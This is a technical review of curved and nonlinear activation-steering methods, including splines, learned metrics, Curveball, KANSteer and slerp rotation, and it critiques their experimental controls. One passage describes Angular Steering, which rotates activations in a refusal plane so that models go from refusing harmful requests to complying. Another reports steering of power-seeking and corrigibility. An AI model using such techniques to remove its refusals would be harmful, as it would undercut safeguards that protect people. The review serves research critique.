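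Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill in the predicted frames. With steering along the straight path, the car became blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, then jumped to its destination. This is a better test than weekdays in one respect, because the car can actually be at any position between the two ends. The failure is also visible in the blurred frames, so detecting it doesn't require a fitted output curve.

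Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes two ways that steering along a straight path can fail in this model. Some paths cross "voids" in activation space, where the predicted image is garbled. Others run into a different part of the curve, and the car appears at the position that part represents. This can happen because the curve bends back on itself, bringing the activations for the far wall close to those for the goal. Staying close to natural activations therefore does not guarantee the intended result, because a natural activation can represent the wrong position.

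The numerical results for the car are less convincing than the images. Distances along the activation and output curves had a correlation above 0.99, compared with 0.06 when the researchers used straight distances between activations. However, this network predicts images and has no built-in distribution over positions, so they constructed one:

p_b ∝ exp(−‖z − μ_b‖ / τ)

where z is the encoder's activation, μ_b is the point on the activation curve for position b and τ is a constant. The probability of each position depends only on how close the activation is to that part of the curve. The "behaviour" is thus a calculation from the activation geometry, and close agreement between the two is almost guaranteed.

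The same problem affects the reverse search. The optimised activations were on average 0.29 from the activation curve, compared with 2.22 for straight paths, but the outputs they had to match were defined by distances to that curve. A more informative variation on this search varied the penalty on target outputs for leaving the output curve. With no penalty, the targets were direct blends of the two ends, and the optimised activations left the activation curve to match them. This confirms that the pullback metric recovers the curve only when the target outputs already follow one.

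### What the design builds in

As in the experiment by Sarfati and colleagues, the curved path uses more information than the straight one. Between Monday and Thursday, the spline passes exactly through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday, where the model should give those answers. The energy at these centroids is also almost guaranteed to be low, because the behaviour manifold passes through the average outputs of the same prompts.

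A simple control would be to join the same centroids with straight segments, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. On the idealised circle, this path is never more than 0.10 from the arc. If it worked as well as the spline, the spline's advantage would come from visiting the intermediate answers, and the smooth curve between them would add little. The ages task is already close to this control. It has 91 centroids and only 50 points on each path, so nearly every point on a long path, such as 36 to 91, is close to a centroid, and the results reveal little about the space between centroids.

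Wurgaft and colleagues also replaced different parts of the activation on the two paths. On the straight path, they overwrote the whole activation. On the curved path, they overwrote only the top 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. This should make no difference for weekdays and letters, because 49 or 48 activations span fewer than 64 dimensions, so the components capture them fully. For ages, with 909 prompts, the remainder could matter. It may still contain traces of the prompt's original answer, which would help explain why even the curved path had a typical overlap of only 0.90.

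Having both methods replace the same part of the activation would remove this doubt. Oozeer and colleagues did this in a retest with many rewordings of each question, and found that straight and spline paths had almost the same energy for weekdays.

Steering at layer 28 may also exaggerate the curve's advantage. With so few layers left, an activation at the last token is already close to a prediction of the next word, so its geometry should resemble that of the outputs. Researchers usually add steering vectors much earlier, where activations are less directly linked to particular answers. Some evidence suggests that curved shapes matter before the model has computed the answer. Engels and colleagues changed weekday answers by moving activations around a circle in early layers, and Goodfire's *Neural Geometry* describes an addition module inside Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations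 of numbers. Repeating the comparison at several layers would show whether the curve's advantage depends on steering near the output.

Both paths end at "Thursday", so if the goal is only to get that answer from the model, passing through Tuesday and Wednesday in order has no value in itself. The intermediate states matter when the goal is a partial change, such as an age between two others, or when a fixed steering vector moves an activation only part of the way. The experiment doesn't test how often ordinary steering vectors fall short like this.

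The known order and single-token answers of these tasks also help the curved method. Behaviours such as refusal affect whole replies, and Wurgaft and colleagues expect any geometry behind such behaviours to be less visible in the outputs. They suggest that these behaviours may need several geometric structures or an entirely different kind of object.

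## Learned metrics and a second test of curved steering

Fitting a curve through centroids requires a label for every prompt and an order for the labels, so it only works for concepts whose structure the experimenter already knows. To avoid needing either, Oozeer and colleagues trained a small network to learn a metric from the model's outputs, then steered along short paths under that metric. They used the same four tasks as Wurgaft and colleagues and included straight and spline paths as baselines, so their paper is also a second test of the spline. This time the spline had almost no advantage over the straight line.

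### Turning output distances into a metric

The network is an encoder φ, which compresses a layer-28 activation of 4,096 numbers into a short code. The code has one number for each possible answer, so 7 for weekdays and 91 for ages. Oozeer and colleagues trained the encoder so that the distance between two codes would match the Hellinger distance dᵢⱼ between the two output distributions, by minimising the average over pairs of

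(‖φ(hᵢ) − φ(hⱼ)‖ − dᵢⱼ)² e^(−0.1 dᵢⱼ)

The exponential factor gives only slightly more weight to pairs with similar outputs. Hellinger distances never exceed 1, so the factor stays between 0.90 and 1.

The encoder's Jacobian J(h), the matrix of its derivatives, then gives a metric:

G(h) = J(h)ᵀJ(h) + εI

A small step δ changes the code by about Jδ, and if training has worked, the length of Jδ is close to the size of the change in the outputs. The learned metric can therefore stand in for the exact pullback metric, and it takes less compute because the exact metric needs a Jacobian through the model's remaining layers.

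An exact output metric does predict the effect of small steps. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested one based on the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For small changes, the KL divergence is four times the squared Hellinger distance, so the two give the same metric up to a constant. The predicted change in output is

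KL ≈ ½ δᵀG(h)δ

Picozzi compared this prediction with the measured change for 99 combinations of model, layer and prompt, from 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured to predicted change had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Steering usually takes much larger steps, so the metric has to be added up along a path.

An output metric doesn't keep the path near natural activations, however. Oozeer and colleagues say that steps off the manifold are long under their metric because the encoder compresses those directions, but their formula implies the opposite. If a step barely changes the code, Jδ is close to zero, and the step's length is little more than what the small ε term contributes. A path could therefore move far from every natural activation while adding almost no length, as long as the outputs stayed the same.

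The method doesn't need labels or their order to fit the metric. The experimenter still has to list the words that count as answers, such as the seven days, because the output distances depend on that list. The number of answers also determines the length of the code. In the experiments, every path ran between two class centroids, which require labels to compute. A user without labels could fit the metric but would need another way to choose where the path should end.

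### Shortening a path of 50 points

For a straight line or a spline, a formula gives the path directly. Under the learned metric, Oozeer and colleagues had to search for it. They placed 50 points on the straight line between two centroids, held the ends fixed and moved the others to reduce the total length

L = Σₖ √( ‖J(πₖ)Δₖ‖² + ε‖Δₖ‖² )

where πₖ is the k-th point and Δₖ is the step from it to the next. They used L-BFGS, an optimisation method that estimates the curvature of the function it is minimising from recent gradients.

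To save computation, they left out part of the gradient. Moving a point changes the steps on either side of it and also changes the metric, because J depends on position. They recomputed J as the points moved but treated it as constant when calculating each gradient. If a metric makes steps longer in empty regions but treats all directions alike, as the density metric does, only the omitted part would push the path out of an empty region. Without it, the points slide back and forth along the straight line. The learned metric treats directions differently, so its paths can still bend, but they may not be the shortest ones.

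The search took about 30 seconds per pair of centroids, compared with about 3 minutes using the exact output metric. Oozeer and colleagues also trained a second network to produce paths in a single pass, which would take about 50 milliseconds. Its curves bulged too far from the straight line, so the team left them out of the main results.

### What the endpoints reveal

The table gives the naturalness energy of each path (how far its outputs deviate from the fitted output curve) and the probability of the target answer at the path's end. Each value is an average over 21 pairs of centroids for weekdays and 50 for the other tasks.

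| Task | Possible answers | Energy, straight | Energy, spline | Energy, learned | Target probability, straight and spline | Target probability, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 0.0085 | 0.049 | 0.202 |
| Months | 12 | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 0.0456 | 0.128 | 0.467 |
| Letters | 22 | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 0.0352 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Ages | 91 | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 0.5308 | 0.138 | 0.785 |

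The learned path had the lowest energy for weekdays and months and the highest for letters and ages. It also gave the target answer more probability in every task, which Oozeer and colleagues present as a strength of the method.

But all three paths end at the same centroid, so their shape can't explain why the results differ there. They differ because the methods replaced different amounts of the activation. The researchers overwrote all 4,096 numbers for the learned path, but only the top 64 principal components for the straight and spline paths, keeping the rest of the prompt's own activation. The target probability therefore compares two ways of inserting an activation and contains no information about the metric. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage comes partly from an architectural choice.

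The same problem undermines their test of other encoders. They trained 15 encoders for weekdays and seven for months on the 64 components instead of the full activation. Some learned output distances, some learned distances through a graph of neighbouring activations, and one for each task learned only to reconstruct its input. None steered the model. Each gave the target exactly the same probability as the straight path (0.049 for weekdays, 0.128 for months) and had almost the same energy.

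The probabilities had to be identical because these paths also ended at the same centroid and replaced the same 64 components. The similar energies suggest that those components had little effect on the answer along the paths either. The smaller encoders were also worse at matching distances. On weekdays, the distances between their codes correlated at 0.32 to 0.69 with the distances they were supposed to match, compared with 0.93 for the full-size encoder. These failures don't show that a good metric needs all 4,096 dimensions.

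Oozeer and colleagues did not test a straight path that replaces the whole activation. Wurgaft and colleagues used one in the original experiment, and its weekday energy averaged 0.019 per point. If the new energies are also averages over the path, as their definition implies, a straight path with full replacement might lower the energy most of the way from 0.101 to 0.0085. The prompts differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the learned metric may account for little of the twelvefold improvement. Oozeer and colleagues list straight and spline paths in the full space among the most direct follow-ups.

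### Agreement with the exact metric

For the weekdays, Oozeer and colleagues also computed the exact output metric by differentiating through the last few layers, and ran the same search with it. The exact and learned metrics gave the same results on every measure, with an energy of 0.0085, a target probability of 0.202, and a weekday as the most likely token at every point. On average, the points on the two paths differed by only 0.2% of the distance between the ends.

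They conclude that the encoder is a sound substitute for the exact metric. It may be, but both searches started from the same straight line. If neither moved far from it, the paths would be similar even if the metrics differed.

The εI term makes this more likely, because on its own it favours a straight line. The outputs moved a total of 0.31 in Hellinger distance along the learned path, or 0.44 in the square-rooted probabilities that the exact metric uses. With ε = 0.001, the default for the exact metric, the two terms are equal when

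(0.44/D)² = 0.001

where D is the distance between the centroids and the outputs change evenly along the path. This gives D ≈ 14. If typical centroids are further apart than that, the flat term outweighs the output term over much of the path. Measuring how far both paths ended up from their starting line would show whether the metric had shaped them.

### Where the spline's advantage went

In the original experiment, the straight path had about 2.8 times as much energy as the spline on average. In the retest, the spline's energy was 0.3% lower for weekdays and 11% lower for letters, but 3% higher for months and 10% higher for ages.

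The two sets of energies also disagree in ways that rescaling can't fix. The straight path's energy for letters was about 7.5 times its energy for weekdays in the original experiment, but only about a quarter of its energy for weekdays in the retest. The two experiments must therefore differ in more than how they add up the energy.

In the original test, the straight path replaced the whole activation while the spline replaced 64 components. In the retest, both replaced 64. This difference can't explain the original advantage for weekdays, because 64 components captured all the variation among the 49 original prompts.

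The retest used 1,029 weekday prompts, made by wording the same 49 questions in 21 ways. Their activations can vary in up to 1,028 directions, so 64 components may leave out much of the variation, including traces of the prompt's own answer. The procedure effectively replaced the whole activation in the original test, but it probably replaced only part of it in the retest. At the end of the path, the target day was the most likely token for only 6 of the 21 pairs. A weekday was the most likely token at only 4% of points on the straight path and 5% on the spline. Since both paths rarely produced weekdays, we can learn little about which is better by comparing their energies.

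The model may have differed too. The retest's main text lists the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, but an appendix lists the plain version, which Wurgaft and colleagues used. An instruction-tuned model is more likely to begin with "The" or restate the question. The original prompts ended in "A:", which strongly encourages a one-word answer, and Gupta and colleagues found that with those prompts the plain model gives the seven days 74% of the probability. In the retest, even replacing the whole activation with the target's centroid gave the target day only 20%. Averaging over 21 wordings may also have blurred the centroids.

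Ages challenge the original result more seriously, because the spline did steer the model in that task. For every pair, the target age was the most likely token at the end of the path, and 95% of the ages in between were the most likely token at some point along it. Yet the spline's energy was slightly higher than the straight path's. Unequal replacement could also have mattered for ages in the original. The spline's lower energy there may therefore have depended on the mismatch, although the spline still moved through the ages in order.

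On ages, the spline's outputs travelled a total Hellinger distance of 8.1. Oozeer and colleagues conclude that the curve overshot, because no two distributions can be more than 1 apart. But a path's length is the sum of its steps, so it can exceed 1. Two ages picked at random are about 31 years apart on average, so 8.1 works out at about 0.26 per year, which is reasonable for outputs that pass through each age in turn.

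### Natural outputs without steering

An edit that does nothing can get a lower energy than one that steers successfully, because the energy at each point is the distance to the nearest natural output, whichever answer that output represents. If an edit has no effect, every prompt keeps its own output, and the energy measures only the usual scatter of outputs around the fitted curve. Successful steering has to move the output from one answer to another and may pass through unnatural states on the way. For example, if steering blends two distributions with no outcome in common, the halfway blend is log √2, or about 0.35, from either end. The average distance over the whole path is about 0.11 if no natural output lies closer than the two ends.

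Oozeer and colleagues use this to explain why the learned path lost on letters and ages. In their view, only the learned path moved the model decisively, while the baselines stayed close to where they started. The straight path on ages fits this explanation. Its outputs travelled 0.54 and the target ended with 14% of the probability, compared with 1.10 and 79% for the learned path.

It doesn't fit the spline, whose outputs travelled much further than the learned path's on ages. On letters, the spline's outputs also travelled further (0.63 compared with 0.25), yet its energy was still lower and the target probabilities were similar. It also doesn't fit weekdays, where the baselines hardly steered but still had high energy. Either the partial replacement disturbed the answer without redirecting it, or these prompts produced outputs far from the class averages even before editing. Measuring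 the energy of unedited prompts would distinguish these cases.

The encoder's learned distances offer another explanation for the result on ages. Because Hellinger distance levels off once two distributions barely overlap, the shortest route between two distant ages is a direct blend of their distributions. For two distributions with no overlap, that blend has length π/(2√2), or about 1.11. The outputs along the learned path covered a length of 1.10, and only 14% of the ages in between became the most likely token. The method apparently found nearly the shortest output path, which skips most of the ages. Blending probably explains only part of the path's energy, since 0.53 is well above 0.11 if the reported figures are averages.

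Training the encoder on distances along the output curve would favour an orderly path, but fitting that curve requires the labels and their order, which the method was designed to do without. Modell and colleagues linked each activation for a calendar year to its nearest neighbours and measured distances along the links. Doing the same with outputs might recover the order without labels.

A path can also have low energy even though the outputs change abruptly along it. Gupta and colleagues moved a weekday activation around the ring at a steady speed. At layer 28 the outputs changed fairly smoothly, but at layer 2 they changed in steps, staying almost constant near each day and shifting quickly in between. They also measured how strongly the activation at layer 28 responds to small changes at layer 2, using the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).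 The square of this norm is the sum of the diagonal entries of JᵀJ, so the norm reflects how long steps typically are under a pullback metric, whatever their direction. The norm was lowest at the seven days and rose between them, both on the ring and at other distances from its centre. Steering at layer 2 could therefore produce natural outputs at most points without producing a state halfway between two days. Both tests of the spline steered at layer 28, where this would be hard to see.

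### Comparing methods at the same strength

A fairer comparison adjusts every method until it produces the same intended change, then measures what else has changed. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, did this for three changes to verbs, such as "run" to "runs". They worked with the exact output metric instead of a learned one. If q is the direction in which the concept's score rises fastest, and ρ is the desired increase, the step that disturbs the output least is

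δ = ρ G⁻¹q / (q · G⁻¹q)

With a flat metric, G = I and the step follows q. The output metric turns the step away from directions in which small movements change the output a lot. Because G varies between points, Wang and colleagues took several small steps and recomputed the direction each time.

They increased the strength of each method until the altered verb form reached a set probability relative to the original form, then measured the KL divergence over all the other tokens. Following q with a flat metric produced a larger divergence than using the output metric, by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama 3 8B and 2.5 in Qwen3 8B. For the difference-of-means vectors of Panickssery and colleagues, the corresponding factors were 1.4, 2.2 and 1.8. The results for the two larger models come from early and middle layers, where researchers more often steer.

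This is better evidence for an output metric than the energies in the four arithmetic tasks, because no method could gain by steering less. The method was likely to show some advantage, since it minimises roughly the same quantity that the test measures. A change of verb form is also much simpler than a change in the character of a whole reply, and the experiment didn't measure distance from natural activations. Its results fit the finding by Azizi and colleagues that a few sensitive directions cause much of the damage, and such directions could exist whether or not natural activations lie on a curve.

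## Curved steering of behaviours with no known shape

Humour, rudeness and power-seeking have no obvious order of values through which to fit a spline. They also shape whole replies, so there is no short list of answer words from which to build an output metric. For such behaviours, the path has to come from the activations themselves. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, in *Beyond Linear Steering*, take a separate direction at each activation from the gradient of a trained nonlinear classifier. Curveball steering, a method for language models, and KANSteer, a method for image generators, instead compress the activation into a short code, take a straight step there and convert back:

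a' = a + f(z + αd) − f(z)

Here z is the code of activation a, d is a step shared by all inputs, α is the steering strength, and f is a decoder that turns codes into activations. If f is nonlinear, the same step in the code moves different activations in different directions.

### A straight step in kernel space

Curveball steering comes from the researchers who measured the distance ratios described earlier. It gets its codes from kernel PCA, an extension of principal component analysis that first expands each activation with products of its entries. A degree-2 kernel is

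k(x, y) = (x·y + 1)²

which equals the ordinary dot product of the expanded versions of x and y. If x has two entries, its expanded version is (x₁², x₂², √2 x₁x₂, √2 x₁, √2 x₂, 1). An activation in Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 entries and would expand to about 2.1 million, but the kernel gives the dot products without computing the expansion.

The method has four steps:

1. Compute the kernel for every pair of training activations (at most 2,000 of them) and run PCA on the resulting matrix, after centring it. Keep the top 20 components. The code z of any activation is then 20 numbers, each a weighted sum of its kernel values with the training activations.
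2. Average the codes of the examples that show the trait and of those that don't. The difference between the two means is d, and steering moves the code to z + αd.
3. Convert the new code into an activation. Usually no activation has exactly that code, so the decoder f only estimates one.
4. Add back the residual a − f(z), which is the part of the original activation that the code failed to capture.

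Restoring the residual produces the formula above and guarantees that nothing changes when α = 0. It also assumes that whatever the code leaves out should stay the same as the activation moves. The weekday experiments give some support for this assumption, since Gupta and colleagues found that the preceding text shifts the whole ring without turning it much.

The method still uses one constant vector, but in a different space. On the weekday circle, the vector for "three days later" would therefore average to zero with any kernel.

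### Where the bend comes from

With degree 1, the kernel is x·y plus a constant, which centring removes. Kernel PCA then gives the same codes as ordinary PCA, z = Wᵀ(a − m), where m is the mean activation and the columns of W are the top 20 principal directions. PCA's decoder is f(z) = m + Wz. Since d = Wᵀv, where v is the usual difference-of-means vector, the steered activation is

a' = a + αWWᵀv

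Linear PCA steering, the baseline in the Curveball experiments, adds the same vector to every input. This vector is the ordinary steering vector projected onto the top 20 principal components.

The match is not quite exact in practice because the researchers used scikit-learn, which learns its decoder by kernel ridge regression. N'konzi and Klus (2026), in *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA*, point out that this decoder doesn't reduce to PCA's when the kernel is linear. The regression shrinks each component by a factor of λⱼ/(λⱼ + λ), where λⱼ is the component's eigenvalue and λ is the regression's penalty. The result is still one fixed vector, but with its components in slightly different proportions.

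N'konzi and Klus propose a different decoder, f(z) = m + Bz, with the matrix B computed directly from the training data. If Curveball used this decoder, every input would take the same step, αBd, even with a degree-3 kernel. All of the method's bending therefore comes from its decoder. Swapping in N'konzi and Klus's decoder would be a good control because it keeps the codes and class means but makes the path straight.

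Which decoder is more accurate depends on the data. On clean images of handwritten digits, ridge regression had up to 43.6% less squared error with polynomial and Gaussian kernels. But with a Gaussian kernel, it put some points from two nested circles on the wrong circle. In steering, such an error could produce an activation that looks natural but represents the wrong thing.

The ridge decoder also limits how well the method can adapt at high strength. In scikit-learn it uses the same kernel as the encoder, so with degree 2 it is a quadratic function of the code, and

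a' = a + αu(z) + α²q

The vector u(z) depends on the starting activation, but q is the same for every input. As α grows, the last term dominates and all activations again move in one direction, by a distance that grows with α². A degree-3 kernel behaves similarly, with a final term in α³. Nothing in the formula keeps a strongly steered activation near natural ones.

### Spheres with adjustable curvature

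In the simulations described earlier, Curveball stayed stable at the high curvatures where linear steering broke down, and its advantage grew with steering strength. Below a curvature of about 2, the two methods did about equally well.

Two choices favoured Curveball here. For the synthetic data, the researchers used a decoder that averages the training points:

f(z) = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

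Apart from the residual, the steered point is an average of data points, so it can't lie further out than they do, however large α becomes. Linear steering has no such limit. Giving linear PCA the same decoder would show how much of the stability came from the kernel.

Spheres also suit a polynomial kernel unusually well. On a sphere, the squared coordinates sum to a constant. Those squares are among the kernel's degree-2 features, so the sphere satisfies a linear equation in kernel space, and a shift between class means preserves that equation. The activations for a trait such as humour have no known equation of this kind.

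### Results in two small language models

The language-model tests used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct, both with under four billion parameters. Another language model wrote several thousand examples for each of eight concepts, four of them behaviours and four of them traits. The behaviour examples were two-choice questions, and the score was the rise in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. Each trait example was a prompt with a plain reply and an exaggerated one. A judge model scored the steered replies from 0 to 100, and the result was the average rise in that score.

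| Concept | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

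Curveball won seven of the eight comparisons on two-choice questions, but on open-ended replies it won only three of the eight and tied one. In Llama, its average effect on the four traits was 28 points, compared with 49 for linear steering.

The biggest win, a rise of 93.4 points, is hard to interpret. It means that unsteered Phi gave the corrigible answer a probability of at most 6.6%, while guessing between two letters would give about 50%. Phi may have strongly preferred the other answer, or it may have rarely begun its reply with a letter at all. In the second case, steering could raise the score just by making Phi answer in the expected format. The probability of the other letter would distinguish the two cases.

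Linear steering was also surprisingly weak in Phi, never moving a behaviour by more than 2.9 points. Panickssery and colleagues, by contrast, raised corrigibility by 26 points in a larger Llama 2 model by adding a plain difference-of-means vector. Each number in the table is the largest effect over a range of strengths, and the same α can move an activation much further with Curveball than with linear steering. Plotting the effects against the distance each activation moved would show whether linear steering was not pushed far enough.

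The format of the questions could explain why Curveball did better on them. The answers are shuffled, so the one that shows the behaviour is sometimes A and sometimes B. Suppose the activation encodes which letter the model chose and, separately, which letter matches the behaviour. Whether the two agree depends on their product, which a degree-2 kernel includes and a linear method can't represent. Nonlinear steering would then have a real advantage, but it would come from the design of the test rather than from the shape of power-seeking. If so, sorting the examples by answer letter should make linear steering work much better.

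The open-ended results are weak evidence of text quality. The judge scored only the trait, and the second measure, a linear classifier that predicts the trait from the last layer's activations, doesn't measure fluency either. Choosing the strength with the largest effect makes this problem worse, because strengths that break the text aren't penalised. In the refusal experiments by Bodin and colleagues, a judge counted every reply at one strength as a refusal, even though steering had ruined 98% of the replies.

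*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) also makes the intervention depend on the input, by training small changes to the attention weights, and it assumes no particular shape for a concept. Its test is more informative because it scores replies for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, then takes the harmonic mean, which is low if any one of the three is low.

### Do the steps adapt in a useful way?

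The Curveball researchers argue that their method works because it adapts to each activation. In Llama, they compared the length of each Curveball step with the distance between the activation and its partner from the opposite class. The rank correlation was 0.54 for self-awareness, 0.43 for power-seeking and 0.38 for wealth-seeking. It was between 0 and 0.14 for the four traits and −0.42 for corrigibility. They suggest using this correlation to decide when to steer linearly.

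The rule fits the Llama results well. Curveball clearly won on the three concepts with high correlations, lost on four of the other five, and won slightly on the fifth, sadness. But all three high-correlation concepts are two-choice behaviours, so the correlation could reflect the question format. The researchers also proposed the rule after seeing these results, so it needs testing on new concepts.

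They also found that small Curveball steps point in clearly different directions for different groups of activations. This is expected with any curved decoder, and it doesn't show that the directions are good. Adapting the direction to the activation also takes more computation than linear steering, which only adds a vector. For every token it generates, Curveball has to compare the activation with each stored training activation.

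### A learned path through an image model

It is hard to say what a reply halfway between plain and rude should look like. But for many visual concepts the intermediate states are obvious, and an image model can produce them on request. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026) used this to fit paths in FLUX.1, a family of text-to-image models that turn random noise into a picture.

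For each concept they chose five ordered descriptions, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. They generated one image per description, all from the same noise, changing only those words in the prompt. FLUX.1 divides each image into 4,096 patches, and they recorded the vector of 3,072 numbers that block 18, one of the model's layers, adds to each patch.

They then measured how far the three intermediate descriptions lay from the straight direction between the first and last. The measure is 0 if the displacement from the first description lies along that direction and 1 if it is at right angles to it. It was above 0.4 for every intermediate description and usually above 0.7. If the measure is a ratio of lengths, these values are similar to those for the path from Monday to Thursday on the idealised weekday circle, which would be 0.78 for Tuesday and 0.43 for Wednesday.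 They could also arise without a smooth curve, if each description adds some component of its own.

KANSteer has an encoder e, which turns a patch's activation x into a single number, and a decoder γ, which turns that number into a point in activation space. The steering rule is

x' = x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

which has the same form as Curveball's, with a code of one number instead of 20. If the trajectory is straight, γ(z) = c + zw, and the change is

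[c + (z + α)w] − [c + zw] = αw

so the method reduces to adding a fixed vector.

To train it, Butt and colleagues assume that each activation is the sum of something specific to the image and a point on the trajectory. The image-specific part cancels when they subtract two activations of the same patch, so they minimise

Σ ‖γ(e(xⱼ)) − γ(e(xᵢ)) − (xⱼ − xᵢ)‖² + λ Σ max(0, zᵢ − zⱼ)

over all pairs in which description i comes before description j, where zᵢ = e(xᵢ). The second term penalises codes in the wrong order. The experimenter thus supplies the order, and the network learns the spacing and the shape. Both parts are Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which build their outputs from learned functions of one variable. In the decoder, each of the 3,072 outputs is mainly a spline in z, so the trajectory is a close relative of the curves that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted through centroids.

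### How the image method compared

The only baseline was a straight direction fitted to the same examples, so, unlike in the weekday experiments, the two methods had the same information. For each description, the researchers chose the steering strength at which each method's images best matched the text. They fitted the trajectory to the version of FLUX.1 that produces an image in one step, then reused it in a four-step version and in a model that takes 50 steps.

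The curve did better on average in all three. In the one-step model, directional CLIP, which measures whether the image changes in the way the text does, rose from 0.108 with linear steering to 0.170 with the curve. FID, which measures how far a set of images is from those the model generates when prompted directly, fell from 47.9 to 28.6. In the example images, linear steering tended to keep hair straight and then jump to curls, while the curve produced wavy hair in between. Linear steering did better in some individual comparisons, such as a tree in autumn, where its directional CLIP was 0.155 and the curve's was 0.098.

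Butt and colleagues take the difference in FID as evidence that linear steering drives images away from the natural distribution. But FID compares whole sets of images, so it also rises if a set has too few examples of wavy hair, even when every image looks natural. Scoring each description separately would help to distinguish between these two causes.

The path's shape may explain only part of the curve's advantage. Averaged over the ten concepts with detailed results, directional CLIP in the one-step model was 0.136 for the curve and 0.080 for the straight direction at the middle description, and 0.258 and 0.166 at the last. A straight line can reach an endpoint, so the curve should have little advantage there if its only benefit is passing through the right intermediate states. The fitted direction may have missed the endpoint, and using the difference between the first and last means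 would fix that.

Another possible reason is that KANSteer treats each patch differently. Linear steering adds the same vector to patches showing hair and patches showing the wall behind it, whereas KANSteer can move the hair patches a lot and the wall patches only a little. A useful baseline would keep the direction fixed but learn how far to move each patch. If it matched KANSteer, the benefit would come from adjusting the step size for each patch rather than from following a curve.

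The trajectories are only moderately curved. For hair, the most curved example reported, a straight line accounts for 75% of the variation along the learned path. On new images in the one-step model, the curve left 47% of the variation between descriptions unexplained, compared with 62% for the straight direction.

In a last test, the researchers fitted both methods to the first three descriptions and steered towards all five. The curve again did better, with a directional CLIP of 0.110 compared with 0.050. They conclude that it had captured a continuous structure, but the decoder has no curve to follow beyond its training range. The splines are zero there, and what remains is

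γ(z) = SiLU(z) w

where SiLU is a fixed function of one number and w is a learned vector. Changing z then moves the activation back and forth along w, in a straight line. The better results on unseen descriptions must therefore come from a better direction or from treating patches differently.

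## Rotating activations instead of adding to them

*Curveball Steering* and KANSteer learn from data how each path should bend. A simpler proposal fixes the shape in advance by treating an activation as a point on a sphere around the origin, with a radius equal to the activation's length, and rotating it towards a target direction.

Let ĥ = h/‖h‖ be the activation's direction, μ a target direction of length one, and θ the angle between them. Spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, gives the steered activation

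h' = ‖h‖ [sin((1 − t)θ) ĥ + sin(tθ) μ] / sin θ

where t is the fraction of the angle to cover. At t = 0 nothing changes, and at t = 1 the activation points exactly along μ.

Suppose an activation is (10, 0) and the steering vector is (0, 10). Adding them gives (10, 10), which is turned by 45 degrees and has grown to a length of 14.1. Slerp with t = ½ gives (7.07, 7.07), which is also turned by 45 degrees but still has length 10.

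Addition also turns longer activations less, while slerp turns them by the same angle regardless of length. Adding the same vector to (100, 0) turns it by only 5.7 degrees, whereas slerp with t = ½ still turns it by 45 degrees.

### What normalisation undoes

Most current language models normalise an activation before each attention or MLP block reads it. The usual method, RMSNorm, computes

h̄ = g ⊙ h / RMS(h)

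where RMS(h) is the root mean square of the activation's entries and g is a learned list of weights, multiplied in entry by entry. Making h longer increases RMS(h) by the same factor, so h̄ doesn't change. The next block therefore gets the same input from (10, 10) as from (7.07, 7.07).

Normalisation removes the extra length from the next block's input, but the model adds each block's output to the unnormalised activation h, not to h̄. Later blocks therefore have less influence on the direction of a longer activation. If the next block adds a vector of length 5 at right angles, it turns the activation of length 10 by 26.6 degrees but the one of length 14.1 by only 19.5 degrees.

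### Rotation in a fixed plane

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, introduced an early version that rotates activations within one fixed plane. One axis of the plane is a difference-of-means direction for refusal. The other comes from the main way in which that direction varies across layers. If b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular unit vectors in the plane, and p is the part of h that lies in it, the steered activation is

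h' = h − p + ‖p‖ (b₁ cos φ + b₂ sin φ)

The user chooses the angle φ by which to rotate the activation within a plane. The rotation leaves the activation's component outside that plane unchanged, along with its total length. The rotation was applied just after each normalisation layer, where a change in length would pass directly into the next block.

The fixed plane limits how far the method can steer. If an activation's projection onto the plane is a fifth as long as the activation itself, no rotation within the plane can raise its cosine similarity with the refusal direction above 0.2.

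Vu and Nguyen tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, moving φ around the full circle in steps of 10 degrees. The models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back again, although the effect was weak in Gemma-2-9B. The 7- to 14-billion-parameter models stayed coherent at every angle. The two 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text across a wide range of angles, including refusal phrases in other languages. Keeping the length of each activation fixed did not prevent this incoherence. Rotating only the activations that already pointed towards refusal made the text more stable.

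### Spherical Steering and its gate

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, dropped the fixed plane and used slerp in the full activation space. Their target μ is the normalised difference between mean activations for correct and incorrect answers. A gate decides how far to rotate each token's activation:

δ = −tanh(κ μ·ĥ)

t = α(δ − β)/(1 − β) if δ > β, and 0 otherwise

Here α sets the maximum rotation, β sets the threshold and κ sets how sharply the gate responds. With β = 0.3 and κ = 20, the gate rotates an activation only if its cosine with μ is below about −0.015. The rotation fraction is 66% of its maximum at a cosine of −0.05 and 95% at −0.1.

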